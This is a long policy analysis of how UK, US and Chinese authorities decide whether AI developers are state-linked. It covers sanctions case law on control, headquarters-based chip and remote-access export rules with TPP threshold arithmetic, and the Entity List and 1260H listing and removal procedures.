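The Court of Appeal gave the broadest answer in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust & Anr* (2023). Two Russian banks were suing the businessman Boris Mints, members of his family and others for $850 million. Russia's central bank owned at least 97.9% of one of the banks, National Bank Trust. The Mintses argued that Putin controlled National Bank Trust and that sanctions therefore prevented the case from going ahead. The trial judge had held that political power over a company did not count as control under the sanctions rules.

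The Court of Appeal disagreed. It found no limit in the regulation on the means of control, and accepted that the test is met when a sanctioned person "calls the shots". It said Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia", and that if this result was absurd, ministers and Parliament should change the regulation. But the court had already decided the appeal on other grounds, so its remarks on control do not bind later courts. The further appeal seems unlikely to settle the point, since the UK Supreme Court's *Mints and others (Appellants) v PJSC National Bank Trust and another (Respondents)* gives the issue as whether a court can enter a judgment debt in favour of a sanctioned party.

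A High Court judge took a narrower view the following month. Litasco, a Swiss subsidiary of the Russian oil company Lukoil, sued a Senegalese buyer for payment for a cargo of oil, and the buyer argued that Putin controlled Litasco. Foxton (2023), in *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor*, was willing to assume that Putin could take control of the company whenever he chose. But he held that the regulation covers "existing influence" over the company's affairs, not control that someone could acquire later, because otherwise Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of.

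Foxton distinguished *Mints* on its facts. National Bank Trust belonged to a central bank that, on the evidence in that case, served as an arm of the Russian government, while Lukoil was not state-owned. He also considered who controlled the matter in dispute, which was what Litasco would do with the money. For an AI developer, evidence of state control over news content therefore does not establish who controls its chips or its decisions about releasing models.

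The UK government wants evidence for each Russian company before concluding that Putin controls it. Its guidance, quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities*, said that he does not control every Russian company "merely by virtue of his occupation of the Russian Presidency".

Power that has never been used is still hard to assess. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026), a request for evidence from businesses, says that a person may control a company without ever having exercised that control. Its example is a sanctioned founder who gives all his shares to associates but keeps a right to replace most of the directors. The example is convincing, but it is an easy case because a right to appoint or remove a majority of the board already meets a separate part of the UK test. It does not help a bank decide about a company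 that a president has no formal right to control but could probably influence informally.

Businesses face this difficulty most often in cases involving Russia, state-linked entities, politically connected people and trusts, according to the 42 responses summarised in OFSI's *Ownership and control*. OFSI, the Treasury's sanctions office, is still reviewing the test.

Foxton's reading is better for classifying developers. A government that holds a veto has existing influence even if it has never used the veto, because the company must take it into account. A government that would first have to pass a law, issue an order or seize the shares does not yet have that influence. The distinction is less clear where companies routinely obey informal requests, and in those cases officials need evidence of what the company has done.

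### Scholars on ownership and control in China

The best-known case against relying on ownership is *Beyond Ownership* (2015), by Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng. They argued that large private and state-owned firms in China have similar access to markets, subsidies and officials, and carry out government policy to a similar extent, partly because private firms need to stay close to the state to grow large. They also argued that the state controls its own enterprises less than outsiders assume, since managers and local officials pursue their own interests. On this view, an ownership test can understate the state's control over private firms and overstate its control over state-owned ones.

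*Party-State Capitalism in China* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2021) argues that the party now puts its political survival and security ahead of growth, and protects them through party organisations, state investment in private firms and political pressure on business. The ByteDance stake fits this account well. The paper also argues that foreign governments have responded by treating Chinese companies in general as security risks, which makes it harder for any one company to show that it is independent.

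Other researchers have found that private companies still bargain with officials. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan describes how academics, policy researchers and companies influence the rules before the party leadership approves them. For example, the April 2023 draft of China's generative AI rules made developers responsible for ensuring that their training data was accurate, but the final version in July required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public. In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang describes long periods of lax regulation of technology companies followed by sudden crackdowns, which is hard to reconcile with close daily control.

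Companies have also acted against officials' wishes. Didi, a ride-hailing company that also develops self-driving cars, listed in New York in June 2021 despite regulators' concerns about its data. Within days, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. Regulators were evidently not making Didi's decisions when it listed, but its punishment gave other companies a strong reason to consult them first.

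These findings can be compatible, because the same company may lobby against costly rules, obey at once on censorship and never receive a request about military work. The scholars disagree mainly about how much one can infer about a particular company from the state's general influence. Neither *Beyond Ownership* nor *Party-State Capitalism in China* was written to classify individual AI developers, so an official who cites them for that purpose still needs evidence about the developer. The best evidence comes from cases where the company and the state wanted different things.

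### Why a duty to obey is not enough

Some critics of Chinese developers argue that these details don't matter, because the state can compel any company to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A privately owned developer with no party official on its board may still have to hand over data or a model.

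But if such a duty made a company a state actor, private companies in most countries would be state actors. British ministers can order communications companies to maintain the ability to remove encryption. In 2008, Congress let US officials direct communications providers to help collect foreigners' messages. The Dutch government used a similar power at Nexperia, where it held no shares. Foxton made a similar point in *Litasco*, noting that many governments can take control of local companies or their assets.

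Supporters of the argument can reply that these powers differ in practice. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in 2025 after reportedly receiving an order, and challenged the government before a tribunal. A Chinese developer would be much less able to resist a security order. Foxton accepted that the obstacles to using such powers vary greatly between countries and was willing to assume that Russia had none.

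A state's power to compel developers is a good reason to treat developers from some countries with more caution, especially if they hold sensitive data or promise to keep a model secure. But that power applies equally to every developer in the country, so officials who think it is enough to make a developer state-linked should say that they are classifying developers by country.

### Evidence of control, from strong to weak

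1. The company changed a decision at the government's request, against its own commercial interest. This is the best evidence, but it covers only that kind of decision.
2. The government has an enforceable veto or can appoint most of the directors. The charter or shareholder agreement should show this, and the government need not have used the power.
3. A serving official sits on the board, or the articles give a party committee a say before the board decides.
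4. The company depends on government money, contracts or computing power that it could not soon replace.
5. A state fund holds a minority stake with only the usual investor protections.
6. The company has a party organisation, or its founder has an honorary political post. Both are common among large private companies in China.
7. The law obliges the company to assist the government. This is evidence about the country, and says almost nothing about the particular company.

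## Tests based on where a company is headquartered

Officials who use a headquarters test only have to find where a company and its ultimate parent have their head offices. They don't have to show that a government owns or controls the company. The United States applies such a test to sales of advanced AI chips and, since November 19, 2026, to chips in foreign data centres that rent out computing power.

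The test covers companies from Macau and from Country Group D:5, the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the list at more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS bases the list on the State Department's embargoes, so it can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In December 2023 Cyprus was still on the list, but BIS treated it as effectively removed because the State Department had suspended its embargo on Cyprus, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023).

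### From buying chips to renting them

The headquarters test dates from the October 2023 chip rule. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials would normally approve licences for destinations outside Macau and the embargoed group of countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or one of those countries. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls by having chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary.

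The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also used headquarters to decide which data centre operators could get easier access to chips. Companies based in listed countries could seek a "universal" authorisation, and most companies based outside the embargoed group and Macau could seek a national one, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

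In the meantime, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 test still applied to the most powerful chips, because the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into a new worldwide licensing system. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the test still applied to those chips.

The rules also left a separate gap for renting chips, because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent someone else's chips there. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to bring remote access under export control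 law, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The November rule addressed the same gap by regulation. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

### How the remote-access rule works

The new rule, at 15 C.F.R. 744.24, controls the chips in the data centre and leaves much of the old position on cloud services unchanged. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out five steps that an exporter can use to work through the rule.

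1. Check whether the goods are advanced AI chips, or servers and other equipment containing them.
2. Find out whether the data centre will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a company whose own headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters is in the embargoed group or Macau. The data centre itself can be in any country.
3. Work out whether that computing power exceeds 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of chip capacity.
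4. Ask whether the exporter has "knowledge" of this use. In US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask.
5. Check whether the customer will use the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The rule exempts these.

If the exporter needs a licence, BIS reviews the application case by case, with no stated presumption for or against it.

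The licence requirement continues after the sale. If a data centre starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold a year after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Exporters normally don't have to count small amounts of US content in foreign-made goods, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this allowance does not apply here.

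Data centres that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. On the rule's wording, they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, and an operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains contestable assertions about the legality of earlier data centre deployments, so a new licence may not settle questions about past business. The rule already applies because it is an interim final rule, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

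### What the threshold means in chips

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, without counting a shortcut that skips zeros. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so an operator can provide at most 757 of them to Chinese customers without crossing the 12,000,000 threshold. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips.

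These figures cover only the computing power available to customers from the embargoed group and Macau, so a data centre with 20,000 chips can stay below the threshold. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, so a cautious operator would add up the computing power available to all such customers rather than assess each customer separately.

Operators must also count "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose a Norwegian operator has two sites, each with 400 H100s for Chinese customers. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, about half the limit. If the sites are linked, they count as 12,665,600 TPP and the rule applies.

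The Diffusion Rule had a more generous allowance for small sales. It would have let exporters send a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. The allowance applied to chips shipped in a year, whereas the new threshold applies to capacity that customers can use.

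### Headquarters, ultimate parent and ownership

A company can fall under the rule because of its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed group or Macau, but the licence requirement depends on headquarters. A Chinese investor's 10% stake in a Norwegian developer is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but does not by itself make the developer Chinese.

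Finding a company's head office is usually simple, but finding its ultimate parent may require tracing several layers of owners. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to analyse who ultimately owns a customer, wherever it operates. This involves much of the same work as an ownership test, except that the exporter is looking for the parent's location rather than for listed shareholders.

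The May 2026 guidance uses "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" without defining either. A registered address is weak evidence of where a company is headquartered, since a company can have a Cayman Islands parent and run everything from Hangzhou. Better evidence would include where the chief executive and finance staff work, where the board meets and who can replace the directors. If these point to different countries, an exporter would be safer asking BIS for an advisory opinion than relying on the customer's answer.

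The November rule also favours companies headquartered in the United States. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A French cloud company in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor there could receive without one.

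### A Singapore subsidiary and a relocated developer

Merrow AI, an invented company, has its head office in Singapore. A private Beijing start-up with no state shareholders owns all of it.

To sell Merrow even one H100, the seller needs a licence because Merrow's parent is in Beijing, unless a licence exception applies. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not apply here, because it covers data centres that supply such companies, not sales to the companies themselves. But Merrow could rent 700 H100s from the Norwegian operator, because they provide only 11,082,400 TPP, as long as the operator's other customers did not take the total over the limit. If Merrow rented 1,000, the chip supplier would need a licence.

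Merrow could face a stricter licensing policy than its parent. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China case by case if the applicant meets certain conditions. The rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. The parent could therefore have a better chance of a licence in Beijing than Merrow would in Singapore, although both have the same ultimate headquarters.

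Pinemoor is an invented private developer from Shenzhen. Its founders create a new parent company in Tokyo, move there with the senior managers and keep 200 engineers in a Shenzhen subsidiary. If Tokyo really is the headquarters and no Chinese company owns the new parent, the group as a whole no longer meets the test, whatever the founders' nationality. If the founders had chosen Singapore instead, Pinemoor would still need licences for chips there, because Singapore is one of the five countries with a separate requirement.

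If the Shenzhen engineers use rented chips through their subsidiary, the data centre operator has to consider whether that subsidiary is "headquartered" in China, wherever its parent is. The same question arises if the Tokyo company rents computing power "for" the subsidiary. Pinemoor's move therefore helps it most if its technical work moves too.

Relocation sometimes removes part of the risk. A developer that has moved its managers, model weights and customer data out of China is harder for Chinese officials to give orders to. If it has moved only its managers, those officials still have authority over its engineers and offices in China. A headquarters test gives both companies the same result, so judging whether the state's influence has weakened requires looking at what stayed behind.

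### The June 2026 control on AI models

The US control on advanced AI models was much broader. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 Commerce Department directive that required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any "foreign person", including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. This cut off companies and government users in allied countries without notice.

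A headquarters test would have let most of those allied users keep access. It would also have been easier to apply, because a supplier can look up a business customer's head office but may not know the nationality of each employee who logs in. The test can't be applied to individual users, however, so Anthropic would still have needed some way to identify them.

The department did allow some access. The title of a legal update from the law firm Mayer Brown, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, refers to release to "specific trusted partners". That wording suggests that officials approved organisations individually, not every company from an approved country. It does not show whether they judged those partners by nationality, ownership, security or something else. Without published criteria, a foreign company could not tell whether removing a state investor or improving its security would help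 it qualify.

### What the test catches and misses

The main advantage of a headquarters test is that owners cannot escape it by selling a small stake, as they could under the suspended Affiliates Rule, because the sale does not move the head office. The ultimate-parent part of the test is easier to escape, since a Chinese parent could sell enough of a foreign subsidiary to argue that it is no longer the parent.

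The test is much less useful for finding state-linked developers. The table applies it to four invented companies, ignoring any separate licence requirement for the country where the chips are going.

| Developer | Government stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A private start-up in Beijing | None | Covered |
| A state laboratory in Beijing | 100% | Covered |
| A Norwegian developer in which a Chinese state fund is a minority investor | 40% | Outside, if the fund is not its parent |
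| A state-owned developer in a country outside the embargoed group and Macau | 100% | Outside |

If the aim were to identify state actors, the first result would be over-inclusive, the second would be correct, and the last two would miss substantial state ownership. The results are easier to defend given that BIS wants to limit the computing power available for military and intelligence work in certain countries. A private start-up's models could support such work too, and the rule does not require BIS to claim that the start-up is part of the state.

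That defence depends on how well the country list matches the risk. A start-up that builds medical software and refuses military work gets the same initial result as a defence laboratory, and it cannot change that result by proving its independence. The exemption for recommender systems partly corrects this, because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. It also makes the test harder to apply, since an operator must check that a social media company renting chips for recommendations is not training a language model on them.

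Case-by-case review lets BIS treat the start-up and the laboratory differently. The start-up could offer evidence about its owners, customers and intended use, and BIS could attach conditions to a licence. Whether this makes the rule fairer will depend on BIS's decisions. The first group of existing data centres has only until February to obtain theirs.

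## Placing a company on a government list, and challenging the listing

Officials can apply a headquarters test without examining a company's conduct, but to put a company on a list, they have to name it and give a ground, which the company can dispute. For AI developers, the most important lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's 1260H list. The two agencies use different criteria, and their listings have quite different effects.

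### How BIS adds a company to the Entity List

The legal standard for listing a company is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is well short of proof. Officials need facts that they could state, but BIS publishes only a brief reason for each entry, not the evidence.

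The End-User Review Committee, which also can grant exclusions from the Affiliates Rule, decides whether to list a company. Under procedures published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, any department on the committee can propose a company. The committee votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. It needs a majority to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one.

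The four regular members (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can list an AI developer by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it, so a 3–1 vote is enough for listing but not for removal. A 2–2 vote on listing sends the matter to a more senior interagency committee. Any department that disagrees with a result can also appeal to that committee, then to a review board and finally to the president. The senior bodies don't have to be unanimous, so one department can delay a removal but may not be able to stop it.

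Once a decision is final, BIS drafts the entry, which no department has to clear again. The procedures set a deadline for the vote but none for publication, so a company can stay off the list long after the committee has voted to add it. The committee can also inform a party by private letter instead of publishing an entry, so the public list does not show all of its decisions.

A company may only learn of its listing when the rule comes out, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have to give notice or invite comments first. From then on, suppliers need a licence whenever the listed company is a party to the sale, such as the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. BIS allows almost no licence exceptions. In Zhipu's case, the requirement covers everything subject to US export regulations, including goods suppliers could send to other Chinese customers without a licence.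 Suppliers had until February 18, 2025, about a month after the listing, to complete shipments already on their way.

Exporters can always apply for a licence, but BIS normally presumes that it will refuse. For some companies it uses a stricter "policy of denial". In both cases an Entity List entry restricts what the company can receive, so it does not stop Americans from using Zhipu's models.

### Conduct as the ground for listing

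The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a more specific reason for listing the Beijing Academy of AI than for listing Zhipu, which it accused in general terms of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) lists the academy for acquiring and trying to acquire American goods in support of military modernisation. BIS added that the academy had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes".

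The academy is much closer to the Chinese state than Zhipu is, but BIS didn't rely on that, so a takeover by private investors wouldn't affect the ground for listing the academy. BIS also gave the academy a designation that extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made products. Zhipu's January 2025 entry has no such designation, so a supplier outside the United States has to read each entry, even when two developers are on the same list for similar reasons.

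The academy called the decision unjustified. It said that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Neither point refutes the accusation, since a laboratory can publish its research and also build models for an army. But BIS named no military customer or project, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

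The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the same standard to state bodies and private traders. Its November 2024 rule, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, added several institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences for supporting Russia's chemical and biological weapons programme. It also added Agrim Aviation, an Indian company, for sending American goods to Russia and for evasive or misleading behaviour that undermined US checks on where goods had gone. The rule listed four addresses in China, without naming any company, because BIS associated them with shipments to Russia.

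The most recent case involving AI chips is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a final rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse licences. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not say that any chips had been diverted. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

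US officials opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but BIS did not list the company until 17 months later. During those months, an exporter that relied only on the list would have missed a risk that Nvidia had already acted on.

*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the source for this chronology, also describes one of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as an Alibaba subsidiary. The stated ground for the listing does not mention Alibaba, so this claim needs confirmation from company records. Even if Apex is a subsidiary, its entry does not cover Alibaba itself.

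### What makes a company a "Chinese military company"

The Pentagon's test is broader and mixes ownership, control and function. A company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. It must also have one of two kinds of tie to the Chinese state, as WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* explains:

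- It is owned by, controlled by, affiliated with or acting for one of the specified military, security or government bodies.
- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

The June 2026 Federal Register notice shows how a company can become a contributor. The Pentagon listed Geosun, a navigation company, partly because it had received a military production licence. It listed BOE, which makes display screens, partly because the company is in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone". RoboSense, which makes vehicle sensors, is on the list only because of an affiliation with the Chinese army, and the notice does not describe that affiliation.

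A company can also qualify by knowingly receiving government help through science, technology or industrial programmes linked to military planning. The Pentagon counted two Chinese industrial awards as evidence of this: "Little Giant" status, for promising specialist firms, and "Single Champion" status, for leading makers of a particular product. These awards are the only stated ground for listing JA Solar, a solar panel manufacturer. China has given the Little Giant label to thousands of companies, so on its own it is weak evidence of military work. The Pentagon would have a stronger case if it showed what help a company received and how that help served a military purpose.

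The Pentagon gave more grounds for other entries. CloudWalk, which develops facial recognition, has Little Giant status, and the Pentagon also found that SASAC, the state-asset agency, indirectly owns it. The notice doesn't give the size of the stake. The Pentagon said that Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If the evidence supports that claim, the affiliation would be a serious concern for anyone sharing model weights with the company.

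Comparing the two lists shows how poorly either one works as a register of state-linked AI developers.

| Developer | Entity List | 1260H list of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Listed in January 2025 | Not listed |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Listed in March 2025 | Not listed |
| SenseTime | Listed in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang | Listed |
| Alibaba | Parent not listed | Listed |
| DeepSeek | Reportedly approved, but unpublished as of June 2026 | Not listed |

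The Pentagon's 1260H list omits the state laboratory but includes Alibaba, which has no known majority state shareholder. A likely reason is that the laboratory is a non-profit research body and may not meet the list's requirements about commercial activity and operating in the United States. An official who used the list to find state-run developers would therefore miss the clearest example among these five.

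### What a 1260H listing does

When Congress created the list in 2021, a listing mainly damaged a company's reputation. Congress has since added restrictions, and the main ones for AI developers concern Pentagon contracts.

- **Since January 17, 2026,** Pentagon contractors may not use a listed company's AI when working on a Pentagon contract, unless they have a waiver. To get one, a contractor has to show that it has no reasonable alternative and has reduced the risks.
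- **Since June 30, 2026,** the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or one that it controls.
- **From June 30, 2027,** the ban extends to goods and services from other suppliers that include a listed company's products.

The AI restriction became much more important when the government added Alibaba to the list, because companies can download Alibaba's Qwen models and run them on their own computers. A contractor that does so is still using AI that Alibaba developed, so the safest assumption is that the ban applies even if Alibaba receives no money or data.

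Law firms disagree about whether the 2027 ban will cover a listed company's components. WilmerHale says the Pentagon will still be able to buy finished products that contain them. But Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, expect the ban to cover components and say it is unclear whether the regulations will extend to subcomponents. Contractors need to see the final regulations before they can rely on WilmerHale's reading.

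Private American companies with no Pentagon business can still buy from a listed company, but they may have to be careful about selling to it. BIS separately controls exports to military end users in China, and Kobes and colleagues say that a 1260H listing is a red flag that a customer may be one. The exporter then has to investigate. BIS and the Pentagon use different definitions, so a listed company is not necessarily a military end user under BIS's rules.

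Congress has told the president to report within two years on whether any Chinese companies on the list also belong on a Treasury list of military-industrial companies, whose publicly traded shares Americans may not buy or sell. That ban would be a much heavier penalty for Alibaba or Baidu than losing Pentagon contracts.

### Why reports of the June 2026 update differ

News reports and legal alerts differ on how many companies the Pentagon added. WilmerHale counts 65 entities, made up of 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of companies that were already on the list. A report that counts only the new parent companies will therefore give a figure of 17. Alibaba and Baidu are among those 17, and the Pentagon named no subsidiaries for either.

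The Pentagon also removed ten entities, for a net increase of 55. The notice gives no reason for the removals, but WilmerHale says the Pentagon had found that the ten did not operate in the United States. Removal did not clear them of ties to the Chinese military. For instance, the Pentagon removed the finance arm of COSCO Shipping but kept its parent on the list, asserting that the parent officially acts on behalf of the army.

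A listing can also have several dates. A Pentagon official signed the notice on June 5, the department released it on June 8, and the Federal Register published it on June 10. Anyone citing a listing should say which date they mean, especially if a contract was signed that week.

### How politics affects the lists

The Pentagon had published a similar list in February 2026 but immediately withdrew it without explanation. According to WilmerHale, the main difference was that the February version appeared to drop CXMT and YMTC, two large Chinese memory chip makers. Both are on the June list, which came out a few weeks after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing.

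The Pentagon has not said why it changed course. The two chipmakers' ties to the state are unlikely to have changed much in four months, so new evidence about them probably doesn't fully explain the change. The order of events doesn't show that diplomacy was responsible either, since the Pentagon went ahead with a longer list soon after a summit.

The evidence of political influence is stronger for the Entity List. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the End-User Review Committee had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies the previous year, but that the administration had held off on listing them to avoid raising tensions with China. Stan adds that a senior State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. If BIS does list DeepSeek, it will probably cite such conduct rather than the national AI fund's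 small shareholding.

*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, gives more detail. One source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. Philip Luck, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years. BIS did not answer directly, but said it routinely uses the list among other tools.

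Both accounts rely on Reuters' unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other. But public records show the long gap in additions, which fits what the sources said. China's reaction also suggests that the delay had diplomatic value. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted experts who called the delay, if true, a positive signal for relations.

BIS was adding companies again by November 2026, but the seven in the Megaspeed rule did not include DeepSeek, and BIS listed none of them under China. One small batch is weak evidence that officials are still avoiding Chinese companies, but it does not suggest that they have stopped.

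The committee's approval has no legal effect on DeepSeek's suppliers until BIS publishes an entry or sends letters. Even before then, suppliers need licences for advanced chips because DeepSeek is headquartered in China, and the controls on military end users apply to any Chinese developer that meets the definition of one. A supplier that reads a credible report of military work should investigate it even if the company is never listed.

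These delays make a developer's absence from a list harder to interpret than its presence. BIS lists a name only after a committee vote and a decision to publish, so a missing name can mean that officials found nothing, never looked, or found something but delayed the listing.

### China's two lists

China's Ministry of Commerce announced its unreliable entity list in May 2019, shortly after BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei to the Entity List. It issued the rules for the list in September 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also list a company that seriously harms Chinese companies by cutting them off or discriminating against them in breach of normal market practice. It can then bar the listed company from trading with China or investing there, and stop its staff from entering the country.

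In April 2025 the ministry added Skydio, an American maker of autonomous drones, and ten other companies to its list, citing their military technology cooperation with Taiwan. Like BIS, the ministry based its decision on what the companies had done and did not have to claim that the US government owned or controlled them.

The ministry's export control list is closer to the Entity List in its effects. Under China's Export Control Law, the ministry can list foreign buyers and end users that break its end-use rules, may endanger national security, or use controlled goods for terrorism. Chinese exporters may not send controlled goods to anyone on the list unless the ministry makes an exception.

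An American company that complies with US restrictions, for example by ending cloud services to a Chinese developer, could in principle give the ministry a reason to treat it as unreliable. The ministry has discretion, however, and its best-known targets have been arms manufacturers and companies that sell to Taiwan.

As part of the trade truce, China suspended measures under both lists for two months from November 10, 2026. The suspension expires at the same time as the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and the two governments could extend both again. Companies stay on the lists during a suspension, so restrictions can return without any new finding about their conduct. A compliance record should therefore show whether the restrictions are in force on the date of the sale.

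### How a company gets off a list

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule (2008) gave companies an explicit right to ask for removal from the Entity List. The company sends a written request with its reasons to the chair of the committee that decides on listings, and every member department reviews it. The committee should vote within 30 days. If the request fails, the company cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals process, but a department that supports the request can refer it for higher-level review.

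Few companies seem to challenge their listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Procedure for Parties on the Entity List and Unverified List* estimates that the two lists together will produce about five requests a year, each taking three hours of work. Three hours may be enough to write a letter, but a developer accused of military research also has to work out what evidence BIS holds and persuade every department that the evidence is wrong or out of date.

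A challenge based on new information can succeed. In November 2025, BIS removed one Chinese entity and six aliases of another after concluding that they posed no significant risk, according to its *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The removals took effect the day BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it makes it hard to tell how much the trade truce contributed.

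Diplomacy can also be the stated reason for a removal. The rule that added Zhipu and the lithography company Keyi Hongyuan to the list also removed three Indian atomic energy bodies. BIS said the removal would support energy cooperation with India. The three still belonged to the Indian government, and India still had nuclear weapons. BIS kept certain Indian reactors and reprocessing plants on the list, and exporters still need a licence if they know that goods are for prohibited nuclear uses.

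To come off the list, Zhipu would have to show that it does no military research, or has stopped, and give US officials a way to check. Even then, officials could delay its removal for reasons unrelated to the company, as they have reportedly delayed DeepSeek's listing.

The Pentagon has a simpler procedure for the 1260H list. A company emails a request for removal with evidence that the grounds for listing it are insufficient or no longer apply. The June 2026 notice sets no deadline for a reply and does not specify what evidence would be enough. Congress requires the Pentagon to review the list at least once a year, so the Pentagon may also remove a company when it updates the list.

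Some companies have both requested removal and sued. AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, sued in August 2024, and the Pentagon removed it from the list that December. The court had not ruled on the merits, so the case set no precedent for other companies.

A company on China's unreliable entity list can apply for removal after correcting the conduct that put it there. An arms manufacturer listed for selling to Taiwan would presumably have to stop those sales. It is less clear what an AI developer would have to do if the ministry listed it for complying with American law.

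### Why companies sue the Pentagon more than BIS

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a federal court to set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence. Congress exempted most export control decisions from this review. A company on the Entity List can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but these claims are much harder to win.

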